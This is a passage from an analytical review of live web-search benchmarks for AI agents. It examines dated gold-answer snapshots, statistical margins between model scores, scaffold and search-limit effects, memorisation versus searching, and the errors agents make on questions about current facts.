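Judging is harder when there is no short gold answer. Huang and colleagues measured agreement in *EverydayBench* with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people checked whether 90 web pages supported the claims that cited them. The judge's average agreement with them was 0.71, compared with 0.81 between the two people. On answer quality, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63 and 0.64), but people often disagreed.

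### Dated snapshots

If one paper reports 75% on a live benchmark and another reports 77%, a reader can't tell without dates whether the agents were scored against the same gold answers. Wang and colleagues therefore identify each result by its question, its date and the gold answer saved on that date. They require the same questions and snapshot when comparing models on one day. To follow a model over time, they keep the questions the same and score each run against that day's gold answers.

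In *LiveSearch*, a question's ID depends on its data request, its company and which value it extracts, but not on any date, so the ID stays the same when the answer changes. If a snapshot lacks an answer to any question in the test, the scoring software stops instead of using an older value.

A snapshot of gold answers doesn't preserve the web that the agent searched. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for searches that involve images, also records the search provider, the time, each query and the ranked results. Such a record shows which results the agent got, but not what a different query would have returned that day.

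Stored records make only part of a test repeatable. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which evaluates the full logs of long searches, keeps the records of 1,600 runs so that others can recalculate its totals exactly. However, rerunning the judge models may produce different verdicts because their providers update them, and the cited pages may no longer open.

### Equal scores with different correct answers

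Wang and colleagues tested three models on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September. They left out 15 September because the tool for opening pages had failed.

| Model | Correct on 14 September | Correct on 16 September | Turned wrong | Turned right | Correct on both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 | 47 |

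DeepSeek scored 67.1% on both days, although the verdict changed on 22 questions, about a quarter of the set. It was right both times on only 54% of all questions. The small lead that Kimi and GLM had on the first day was gone by the third day.

Changing gold answers explain only part of this turnover. On the 56 questions whose gold answers differed between the two dates, the three models together gained 29 correct answers and lost 20. On the other 29 questions, they lost 14 and gained none. If the agents had only been inconsistent, we would expect some gains there too. Perhaps the search service or the page tool worked less well on 16 September. The models may also have failed on the same few questions, which would make the 14 losses weaker evidence than they seem. Each agent ran only once per day, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed in a second run on the same day.

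The total score swings more on RT-QA, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.1% on 10 January, 41.6% on 11 January and 33.9% on 12 January. Zhou and colleagues attribute such swings to agents that read search snippets without opening the pages, so their success depends on what the search engine happens to show. The other seven models also did better on 11 January, by 2.6 points on average, so that day's test may have been slightly easier. An easier test would still not explain about nine points of DeepSeek's rise.

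### Which gaps are larger than chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, a score lies within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of questions would give.

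| Benchmark | Questions | Typical score | Standard error | 95% margin for one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveSearch* | About 110 | 75% | 4.1 points | ±8.1 points | 11.4 points |
| RT-QA | 320 | 45% | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points | 7.7 points |

The six models on the *LiveSearch* leaderboard scored between 70.9% (Kimi K3) and 76.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). If those scores come from about 110 questions, no gap between the models is clearly larger than chance could produce. Establishing even the 5.8-point difference between first and last place would take about 440 questions.

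On RT-QA, 10 of the 28 gaps between pairs of models pass the test. Doubao-Seed-1.8 (46.5%) and GLM-4.7 (45.2%) are clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (37.3%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (35.1%) and Qwen3-235B (30.7%). Claude 4.5 (43.0%) is clearly ahead of only DeepSeek and Qwen, while GPT-5.2 (41.0%) and Kimi-K2 (40.4%) are clearly ahead of only Qwen. The order of the top five models is uncertain. DeepSeek's one-day rise of 11.5 points also exceeds the margin, but it is the largest of 40 day-to-day changes in the data, so luck may have contributed.

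These calculations treat the two models' results as independent, which is too strict when both answer the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so it affects the gap between them less. The more often the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, the smaller the gap that counts as evidence. With 110 questions, the gap between the first and last models in *LiveSearch* would still count only if they disagreed on fewer than about 10% of the questions.

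On the other hand, RT-QA's harder questions share programs with its 154 direct ones, so the benchmark may contain only 154 independent questions. In that case, just four of the 28 gaps pass. Averaging over six days doesn't solve this, because the same questions come up each day.

### The effect of the scaffold and search limits

Changing the scaffold can matter more than changing the model. On LiveNewsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 8 points in the researchers' own scaffold but trailed it by 50 points when each model used its maker's search service. With 200 questions, chance can't explain such a large reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may differ in their prompts, search engines and limits, or that a model may be more familiar with some tools than others.

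They also varied the number of searches allowed per question, while keeping the limit of five page visits:

| Model | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 48.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
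| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.5% | 47.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The ranking depends on how many searches are allowed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 lead with one search, while DeepSeek leads with three or more. Some of the low scores in the first column reflect failure to follow the limit rather than poor searching, because several models tried to search again and failed the question as a result.

Zhang and colleagues report that every model did better with a limit of seven searches than with a limit of one, but the scores didn't rise steadily. Claude's score fell 15 points when the limit rose from five searches to seven, and Gemini's fell 9.5 when it rose from three to five. An agent doesn't have to use its extra searches, so a higher limit shouldn't hurt it this much. The cause is unclear, but Claude's loss is well beyond the margin of about eight points for 200 questions, so it evidently came from something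 other than the choice of questions.

Giving every model the same scaffold and search engine makes a comparison fairer, but the result applies only to that set-up. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a single search service and warns that a model's apparent ability may partly reflect which pages the service covers. *K-BrowseComp* has the same limitation and gives each model only one attempt.

### What benchmark papers disclose

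Readers can allow for these effects only if researchers report how they ran the test. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked whether benchmark papers do this. They had found two scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on the same programming benchmark, obtained with different scaffolds, and couldn't tell after an afternoon's reading whether the scores were comparable.

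One study rated twelve well-known benchmark papers on how they reported five kinds of information: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. It scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question sets averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models, and none described the scaffold and its software environment fully enough for someone to copy them exactly.

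The scaffold item, which applies only to agents, doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Without it, the agent papers would average 0.36. But this is a small pilot study in which one person did all the scoring, and none of the twelve papers introduced a live search benchmark. A low score doesn't mean the researchers ran their tests badly.

The case for reporting the date of each run is especially strong for live tests. Companies sometimes release a new version of a model under an old name, so two papers that name the same model may have tested different ones. On a live benchmark, the gold answers and the web may have changed as well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that the scaffold save all these details automatically after each run, which is more reliable than having researchers reconstruct them later.

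### BrowseComp-Plus and a fixed set of documents

*BrowseComp-Plus* takes the opposite approach and stops the web from changing. Its agents answer questions from BrowseComp by searching 100,195 saved documents.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each of the 1,266 questions with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. The model failed to provide evidence for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download a page that o3 had cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005, of which 830 passed. To make the search difficult, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them.

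With the documents fixed, researchers can change the search engine and leave everything else alone. *BrowseComp-Plus* compares BM25, an older method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that compares meanings:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

The better search engine added at least 14 points for each of these models and more than doubled the scores of the two weaker ones. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search, according to the version of *BrowseComp-Plus* published at the ACL conference in July 2026. That score alone doesn't show how much came from the model and how much from Google.

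A fixed collection also helps to identify why agents fail. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when it received all the supporting documents, so most of its errors came from not finding them. In the main test, agents saw only about the first 400 words of each document. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents.

Searches in these tests are repeatable because the same query always returns the same documents. The model's replies can still vary, and its maker may withdraw the model. The test may also be easier than BrowseComp, because it excludes questions for which o3 couldn't find evidence even when given the answer.

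The collection is tiny compared with the web. To see whether this mattered, the researchers expanded it to 9.8 million documents, almost 100 times as many. With the better search engine, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They conclude that a larger collection wouldn't change the relative ranking of agents or search engines, but they tested only two models, and neither got more than about a tenth of the questions right.

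A fixed collection also can't test whether an agent finds this week's news, and newer models know more of the answers from training. Rebuilding it later is difficult because pages disappear. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, moved the full BrowseComp benchmark to a local set of documents. It reused the pages for the 830 questions but needed search agents to look for new pages for the others, some of whose original sources had expired.

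### Why researchers need both kinds of test

Only a live test can directly measure whether an agent can find current answers on the current web. Its results are hard to reproduce and are most useful for comparing agents that ran on the same day. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark of how web agents cope with changing sites, predicts that measures to block automated visitors will become stricter. An agent could therefore score lower next year because websites block it.

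A fixed collection is better for comparing a new model with last year's, or for telling whether a gain came from the model or the search engine. If an agent improves by ten points on a live test but not on the fixed one, its search service may have improved, or the live questions may have become easier. If it improves only on the fixed test, its model's training data may include some of the answers.

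A dated copy of the web combines some of the advantages of both. For example, researchers could save a copy in October 2026 along with that month's questions, and test later agents on it. In *OWE-Bench*, a set of engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had agents search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, so agents tested on different days had access to the same pages. They caution that this doesn't control how the search engine ranks the pages or what a model already knows. For questions about current events, benchmark makers would also need a new copy with each release.

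A cheaper option is to rerun one unchanged reference agent on every test day. If its score drops by five points between September and October, a similar drop in another agent is weak evidence that the other agent got worse. The reference agent should use an open model that researchers can store, because a company could change a commercial one without telling them. Several reference agents would be safer than one, because a single agent can't reveal every change in the test and its score can move when others don't. For example, most of DeepSeek-V3.2's jump on 11 January was not shared by other agents.

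## Whether live questions measure searching rather than remembering

Renewing questions is worth the effort only if models can't answer the new ones from memory. Papers introducing three live benchmarks report closed-book tests of this.

| Benchmark | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBrowseComp | Below 2% | 28.0–43.2% |
| LiveNewsBench | 3.5–21.5% | 11.0–90.0% |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | 0.0–9.0% | 16.5–44.8% |
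| EvoBrowseComp, Chinese | 1.2–14.0% | 10.8–36.8% |

For EvoBrowseComp, the search scores come from the first version, dated June 2026, and the highest closed-book scores come from a later revision. All these closed-book scores are far below the 44.5% that one model reached on BrowseComp and the 55% to 74% on FreshQA. Models clearly can't answer most of the new questions without searching. It is less clear why they score so much lower on new questions than on old ones, or how much memory still helps them when they search.

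### Guessing the news

The LiveNewsBench questions in this test concern events of November and December 2025. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answered 14.0% of them without search. It almost certainly hadn't learned the answers in training, so it must have inferred or guessed them.

Zhang and colleagues looked at such answers by hand. One question asks which US agency struck a dock in Venezuela that was allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. Many leading models, including GPT-5.2, named the CIA, which has a long history of covert operations abroad. Few agencies could have carried out such a strike, so a model with some background knowledge has a good chance of guessing right. LiveBrowseComp answers are more likely to be obscure film titles or names of software products, which models can rarely guess. No model got more than six of the 335 questions right without search.

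Guessing has little effect on the LiveNewsBench ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking scored 84.5% with search and 10.0% without, so its success rate on questions it couldn't answer from memory, s, is about 83%. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with search and 21.5% without, so its s is about 67%. Ranking the nine models by s instead of total score swaps only GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1. The correction matters more for weak agents. GPT-OSS-120B scored 27.0% with search and 10.0% without, so guesses may account for more than a third of its score.

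### How much of the drop memory can explain

The 11 models in the *LiveBrowseComp* study scored 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp but 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions. Individual models lost 13.8 to 35.8 points, or 28.6 on average. The researchers attribute the drop to intrinsic knowledge dependence, meaning that the models had relied on hypotheses from memory and could no longer do so.

A rough calculation shows how much of the drop comes from losing answers that the models already knew. Six of the models also took a closed-book test on the questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*. The calculation assumes that, when searching, each model kept every answer it had recalled in any of its four closed-book attempts. If the new questions were equally hard, a model's score on LiveBrowseComp, where it can recall almost nothing, should be about equal to its success rate on the BrowseComp questions it had not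 recalled.

| Model | BrowseComp | Recalled without search | Expected with no memory (s) | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 44.5% | 29% | 28.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 21.3% | 48% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 25.5% | 50% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 22.5% | 50% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 19.7% | 51% | 30.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 23.3% | 58% | 33.9% |

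MiniMax scored almost exactly what the calculation predicts, but the other five models scored 12 to 24 points below their predictions. Losing remembered answers explains at most about 10 to 13 points of those five models' drops, which range from 23 to 34 points. The true share is probably smaller, because the calculation counts an answer as remembered even if the model recalled it in only one of four attempts.

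Weaker forms of memory could explain some of the rest. An agent that can't name a television series may still remember an actor who appeared in several short-lived ones, and can start its search there. It has fewer such leads on LiveBrowseComp. Search lengths support this explanation. Agents finished many BrowseComp questions in very few turns, although the question writers had checked that simple searches didn't reveal the answers. These short runs largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

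But an agent can also finish quickly by finding a leaked copy of a BrowseComp question, and new questions have no leaked copies at first. Leaks probably account for only a few points, since Pang and colleagues found that leaks added at most 5.1 points to an agent's total. Search engines may also cover obscure recent pages poorly, which would lower scores on LiveBrowseComp even for an agent that never used its memory.

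### Whether the rankings really changed

*LiveBrowseComp* reports that rankings on fixed benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The paper compares full rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which are both fixed, but 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp.

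With only 11 models, such a difference could easily be due to chance. To compare two correlations, one can convert each correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The two correlations become 1.33 and 0.95, a difference of 0.38. The standard error is 0.35 for each and 0.50 for the difference, if they are independent. The observed difference is therefore less than one standard error.

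The two correlations aren't independent, because both use the same models and the same BrowseComp scores. A test that allows for this gives a 28% chance of a difference at least this large when there is no real one. The published scores give a correlation of 0.77 instead of 0.74, which raises that chance to about 40%. The Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, falls more sharply, from 0.79 to 0.53. The same test gives about a 17% chance of a drop at least that large, so it isn't clear evidence of a real difference either.

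Most of the change comes from DeepSeek V3.2. Without it, the rank correlation with BrowseComp is 0.92 for LiveBrowseComp and 0.86 for the Chinese benchmark, so the new questions preserve BrowseComp's ranking slightly better than the older Chinese ones do. The researchers also report that the gap between the best and worst open models shrank from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on LiveBrowseComp, which they take as a sign that memory had exaggerated the differences. Without DeepSeek V3.2, the gap instead grows slightly, from 9.0 to 10.3.

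DeepSeek's rise may still be real, but memory may have little to do with it. DeepSeek beat GLM 5.0 by 9 points on LiveBrowseComp, but on EvoBrowseComp, which also leaves little room for memory, it trailed GLM-5 by 16 points in English and tied with it in Chinese.

Search limits probably explain some of these differences. LiveBrowseComp allows 250 steps, while Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls on EvoBrowseComp. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best open model on LiveBrowseComp, but it was among the three worst on the English half of EvoBrowseComp, where many of its runs exceeded the limit. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At the next setting down, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. A model's rank can therefore change between an old benchmark and a new one because of the scaffold.

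### People found the old and new questions equally hard

LiveBrowseComp also tested people on questions from both benchmarks, allowing them to use only web search. People who hadn't written any of the questions solved 30% of those from BrowseComp and 31% of those from LiveBrowseComp, and took similar amounts of time. The paper concludes that the questions are equally hard and that models score lower on LiveBrowseComp because they can't rely on memory.

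The human results are good evidence against the objection that the new questions are just much harder for everyone, but weaker evidence that the two sets are equally hard for models. If people tried 100 questions from each benchmark, for example, the difference between the solve rates would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the two sets could still differ in difficulty.

People and models can also find different things hard. A person can use a film database's menus to list films released in March 2026. The agents could search, retrieve the text of a page, and run code. If a new film appears in such a database but hardly anywhere else, the person has an advantage. On BrowseComp, an agent has an advantage because it can check dozens of candidates whose biographies are easy to find. The models' average on BrowseComp was more than twice the human solve rate, so the difficulty of a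 question for people was already a poor guide to its difficulty for models.

A better control would use the same procedure to write questions about equally obscure events from, say, 2022. If models did as badly on those as on the new questions, obscurity would be the main cause of the drop. If they did much better, memory would be a more likely cause, although search engines have had longer to index pages about older events. *LiveSearchBench* made a similar comparison using facts from 2021 and 2025, and less successful searching seemed to explain more of the drop than lost memory did.

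### One new clue in a chain of old ones

A closed-book test shows whether a model can supply the whole answer from memory. A model that knows all but one of the steps fails this test, but when it can search, it only has to look up the missing step.

Suppose a question has five steps, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each step it must look up. An agent that must look up all five succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time, while one that remembers four succeeds 80% of the time. In a closed-book test, both would score zero if neither could guess the steps it didn't remember. With search, their scores would differ by about 47 percentage points, entirely because of memory.

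An agent may be able to answer a LiveBrowseComp question without finding anything recent, because only one of the clues has to be recent. One example question, about an email-marketing tool, links a software vulnerability from 2026 to an older one and asks for the older one's year, 2020. The question also gives a separate clue about the older vulnerability, an attack through two PHP files with very similar names. An agent that remembers those files could give the year without finding the 2026 vulnerability, and one that doesn't could search for the older vulnerability directly.

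In the other published example, the answer is WorkTime, a software product with a recently reported vulnerability. The clues to its name involve a report by the World Health Organization, a solar eclipse and a Canadian developer named after a nest-building bird. None of these clues is recent. Software is usually older than the reports of its vulnerabilities, so a model's training data may well include WorkTime and its developer.

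LiveBrowseComp's recency check doesn't rule out answering from memory, since the older clues may be enough to identify the answer. EvoBrowseComp is stricter, because the answer itself must be based on a new fact.

Researchers could measure partial recall by giving a model the recent facts and removing its search tools. If it then answered correctly, it must have supplied the remaining steps from memory or by guessing. EvoBrowseComp would suit this test because it lists the supporting facts for each question and marks the new ones.

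### The model that wrote the questions

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote EvoBrowseComp's questions and had the highest closed-book scores in the June version, 6.3% in English and 10.3% in Chinese. DeepSeek released the model in December 2025, before the period covered by the new facts. Most of the other models, including two newer ones from DeepSeek, scored below 5%, so better general knowledge probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3.2's higher scores.

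A model may have an advantage on questions it wrote because it tends to make the same assumptions again. If it misread a page and stored the wrong answer, it might make the same mistake when it answers the question. It also decided which older facts were too well known to use, so the questions may suit what it knows. How readily a model guesses could also affect its score, since a model that declines to answer gets no credit. Kimi K2.6 scored zero in English, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge alone.

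The advantage can distort search scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 both scored 30.5% with search on the Chinese questions. GLM-5 answered only 2.5% of them without search, so its s is about 29%, and DeepSeek's is about 23%. Benchmark makers could avoid the problem by leaving the question-writing model out of the ranking or by having several models write the questions.

### Ageing questions and stronger models

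The later revision of EvoBrowseComp adds Claude Opus 4.8, which correctly answered 9.0% of the English questions and 14.0% of the Chinese ones without search. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 6.0% and 8.8%. Over all 800 questions, the newer model got about 33 more right, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The revised paper still gives 11% as the upper limit for models without tools, although Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it on the Chinese questions.

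This looks like a benchmark starting to age, but the newer model may simply be stronger. The older models' scores are the same in both versions, as expected, because a fixed model without search learns nothing over time. A benchmark ages only when new models are released that have learned its answers.

Opus 4.8 had little opportunity to learn EvoBrowseComp's new facts in training. Those facts begin on 1 January 2026, and according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data run to August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.8, an overlap of a month at most. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, however. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, which estimates cutoffs by testing models on past events, often finds dates that differ from the stated ones by months or even years. Still, better guessing and wider knowledge of the older facts probably explain most of the gain.

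Researchers could check this by sorting the questions by the month their answers date from. If Opus 4.8 gained mainly on January's events, it had probably learned some of them. Researchers could also test Opus 4.7, which has the same cutoff. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 would provide a clearer test of ageing, because both could have learned most of the facts in the June version. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page of model specifications, lists their cutoffs as May 2026 and June 2026, respectively.

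There is already good evidence that LiveNewsBench is ageing. In *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), Braintrust, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, tested four models on 1,329 of the benchmark's questions, both without search and with results from the search company You.com. The questions were about events that were then 8 to 16 months old.

| Model | Without search | With search | s |
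|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 72% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 79% |

Without search, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about May 2025 but only 34% of those about December, probably because it had learned more about the older events. The May questions don't seem to be easier, since with search the model scored 80% on them and 86% on the December ones.

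How quickly live questions become answerable from memory depends on the model. For every three months of an event's age, closed-book accuracy rose by 11.6 points for GPT-5.6 Terra but by only 0.7 for GLM-5.2. Benchmark makers therefore need to repeat the closed-book test for each new model rather than rely on a single test at release.

Old questions can also mislead readers about which agent searches best. GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest total but the lowest s, possibly in part because the questions it still had to search for were harder. Braintrust could settle this by comparing the four models only on questions that none of them had answered without search.

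### What obscure questions leave out

LiveBrowseComp's closed-book scores are very low partly because it avoids major news. But people probably ask a search agent about elections, wars and sports results more often than about an eight-minute film, and agents do much better on news questions. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, the top four models answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice news questions correctly. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower when they had to write the answers themselves, but still far above the 28% to 43% on LiveBrowseComp.

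A low score on obscure questions therefore doesn't mean that an agent is unreliable for everyday use. It matters more to people such as investigators and security analysts, who often need facts that few pages mention. Prominent events are difficult in a different way, because an agent has to choose among many reports, some of them early and mistaken. An agent could be good at finding a rare page and poor at making that choice. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking ranked first among 13 models on LiveNewsBench, which covers major events, while DeepSeek V3.2 ranked sixth of 11 on LiveBrowseComp. This suggests that a model can rank differently on the two kinds of test, though the benchmarks also used different scaffolds and compared different sets of models, so prominence may not fully explain the gap.

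Filtering out prominent events is less important if researchers test models promptly. A model finished before an event can't have learned about it, however famous the event became. It can only guess, and on LiveNewsBench guessing scored at most 21.5%. Obscurity mainly protects a question set from later models and from updates released under the same model name. A benchmark that replaces its questions every month or two could therefore ask about prominent events, if its makers ran a closed-book test each time and avoided questions with only a few plausible answers.

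## What agents get wrong on current questions

In January 2026, eight models answered between 30.7% and 46.5% of RT-QA's questions correctly. In *LiveSearch*, which appeared in October, six newer models scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. Both benchmarks have questions about current values and use gold programs to get the answers. Their average scores are about 34 points apart, but the tests differ too much for that gap to measure progress.

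### Why the two scores can't be compared

No model took both tests, and the questions differ in subject and form. *LiveSearch* covers only finance, and each question in its main pool needs a single request for data. RT-QA also covers weather, transport, sport and concerts, and about half of its questions describe their subject through clues. The models got only 33.0% to 46.9% of RT-QA's direct questions right, so the clues aren't the main reason for the low scores. Both sets of questions are in Chinese, so language isn't the reason either. Wang and colleagues even made their test harder by dropping question types that every model in a trial had solved.

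The search tool may matter as much as the model. Hu, Singh and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with several search tools on the same 144 questions about facts that change. It scored 70.1% with OpenAI's web search, 41.0% with the search service Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. Without searching, it scored 48.6%, which is higher than with Tavily or DuckDuckGo.

### How the RT-QA runs failed

Zhou and colleagues sorted more than 7,000 failed runs by cause. The eight models made about 15,400 runs over six days and, by calculation, failed about 9,200, so the analysis covers roughly three-quarters of the failures.

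| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Relying on search snippets without opening the page | 20% |
| Reading only part of a page or list | 15% |
| Using a poor source, such as a blog instead of an official site | 10% |
| Mistaking dates | 20% |
| Inventing an answer | 15% |
| Faulty logic, such as a miscalculation | 10% |

These shares add up to 90%. The paper counts seven kinds of failure, but its text gives no figure for a seventh and doesn't explain the remaining 10%. The first three causes all concern gathering information and together account for 45%.

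Two logs from 13 January illustrate the reliance on snippets. Both concern the question about the highest-scoring NBA team of the past three days, and neither agent opened a page. In one run, a snippet mentioned Charlotte's 150–95 win over Utah, and the agent answered correctly. In the other, where a clue replaced the league's name, the agent missed the Charlotte game and answered Orlando, with 128 points.

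The shares in the table are rough. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the causes, and one run can have several, as when an agent reads only snippets and then invents the missing figure. The table also has no category for wrong gold answers.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a very different mix of errors in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which classified 1,497 errors by six chatbots on questions about same-day BBC reports. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found too little relevant material, and in 32.7% it had used a page on the same topic with different details. Mistaken dates accounted for only 1.8%, a figure the researchers think is too low because the second category includes some date mistakes. Their questions also stated the current date and asked for specific facts from an article, which left less room for date mistakes than RT-QA's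 "yesterday" and "this month". The three judge models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them.

### Mistaking a past date for the present

Zhou and colleagues highlight one kind of date mistake, which they call temporal confusion, where an agent finds the date of a past event and treats it as the current date.

The main example is a question about which exhibitions start at the Shenzhen Museum this month. On 14 January 2026, the correct answer was *Inheritance of Craftsmanship*. The middle version of the question describes Shenzhen only as the city where the Spring Institute opened on 28 October 2025. The agent identified the city but then looked for exhibitions starting there in October 2025 instead of January 2026. The hardest version gives the institute's opening date as two days after the start of World Cities Day 2025 in Shanghai. This time the agent worked out the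 date, found the city, noted that it was now January 2026 and searched for the right month.

The researchers argue that the hardest questions force an agent to plan, and that planning keeps it from confusing past and present dates. As evidence, they cite average accuracy across the eight models, which was 41.2% on the direct questions, 37.0% on the middle ones and 41.8% on the hardest. Every model did better on the hardest questions than on the middle ones.

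However, the levels contain different questions, and the 59 hardest may happen to be about facts that are easier to find than those in the 109 middle questions. A gap of five points between sets this small could also be due to chance. The agreement among the eight models adds little evidence, because they answered the same questions. A fairer comparison would use only facts that appear at all three levels.

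The agent may have done better on the hardest version of the museum question than on the middle one because the wording was less misleading, rather than because the question was more complex. October 2025 is the only date in the middle version, so an agent could read "this month" as the month the institute opened. The hardest version gives no month.

The other published logs don't fit the planning explanation well. In the hardest version of the NBA question, the agent considered the three days after a game in October 2025 before settling on January. In the middle version, which mentions the same game, it went straight to the January dates. In the hardest version of a lottery question, the agent got the date wrong despite its longer chain of reasoning. It was Monday 12 January, but the agent reasoned that it was Sunday and that the evening's draw hadn't happened yet. It then searched for the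 previous Thursday's numbers and reported those, although there had been a newer draw on Sunday.

Agents also sometimes use current web data when the task sets an earlier cutoff, according to *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of practical research tasks.

### What the prompt experiments show

Better instructions about time do help. Zhou and colleagues tested four prompts on Qwen3-235B and kept everything else the same:

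| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16.0% |
| Stresses that the task concerns current information | 24.6% |
| Also requires the agent to fix the current date and convert relative dates | 28.2% |
| Also warns against confusing dates in the search results with the current date | 30.6% |

The total gain of 14.6 points is about 47 of the 320 questions. Only the last step directly addresses temporal confusion, and it added 2.4 points, or about eight questions. Most of the gain came from more general instructions. Even with the best prompt, the model failed more than two-thirds of the questions.

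To test their explanation separately, the researchers added a strong warning on 20 January to give the current time priority over any date in the search results. If temporal confusion made the middle questions hard, the warning should have raised scores on them.

| Level | 10 January | 15 January | 20 January, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 33.0% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Hardest | 39.0% | 44.1% | 37.3% |

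With the warning, the middle questions scored higher than the hardest ones, which Zhou and colleagues say confirms their explanation. But the middle score had barely changed from five days earlier, when there was no warning. The order changed because the score on the hardest questions fell by 6.8 points, or only four of the 59 questions. The warning, changes on the web or chance could have caused that fall.

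The test also had no control run on 20 January, and the middle score had already risen by 7.2 points without the warning between 10 and 15 January. The researchers could settle the question by running several models on the same day with and without the warning. They could also remove the dates from the clues. Agents do sometimes make mistakes because of temporal confusion, but there is little evidence so far that it explains the low scores on the middle questions.

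### Finding the wrong version of a figure

Agents' mistakes on *LiveSearch* came mostly from taking a figure whose definition, period or source differed slightly from the one in the question. Too little searching was rarely the cause. Wang and colleagues report that agents usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages before answering.

For example, when asked for the total value of a US share's trading in a day, some agents multiplied the number of shares traded by the closing price instead of looking up the reported total. If a million shares trade at an average price of $98 and the price closes at $100, this method gives $100 million, but the true value is $98 million. Agents also used their own definition of a crossing when counting how often two moving averages crossed, and took adjusted share prices from websites that used a different adjustment method. The mistakes about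 trading sessions and bond yields described earlier are of the same kind.

Questions that separated strong models from weak ones also tended to involve similar-sounding measures, such as different versions of return on equity, or less familiar data, such as block trades. Nearly all the models solved simple questions about the balance sheets and share prices of companies listed in mainland China. Wang and colleagues don't report how common each mistake was.

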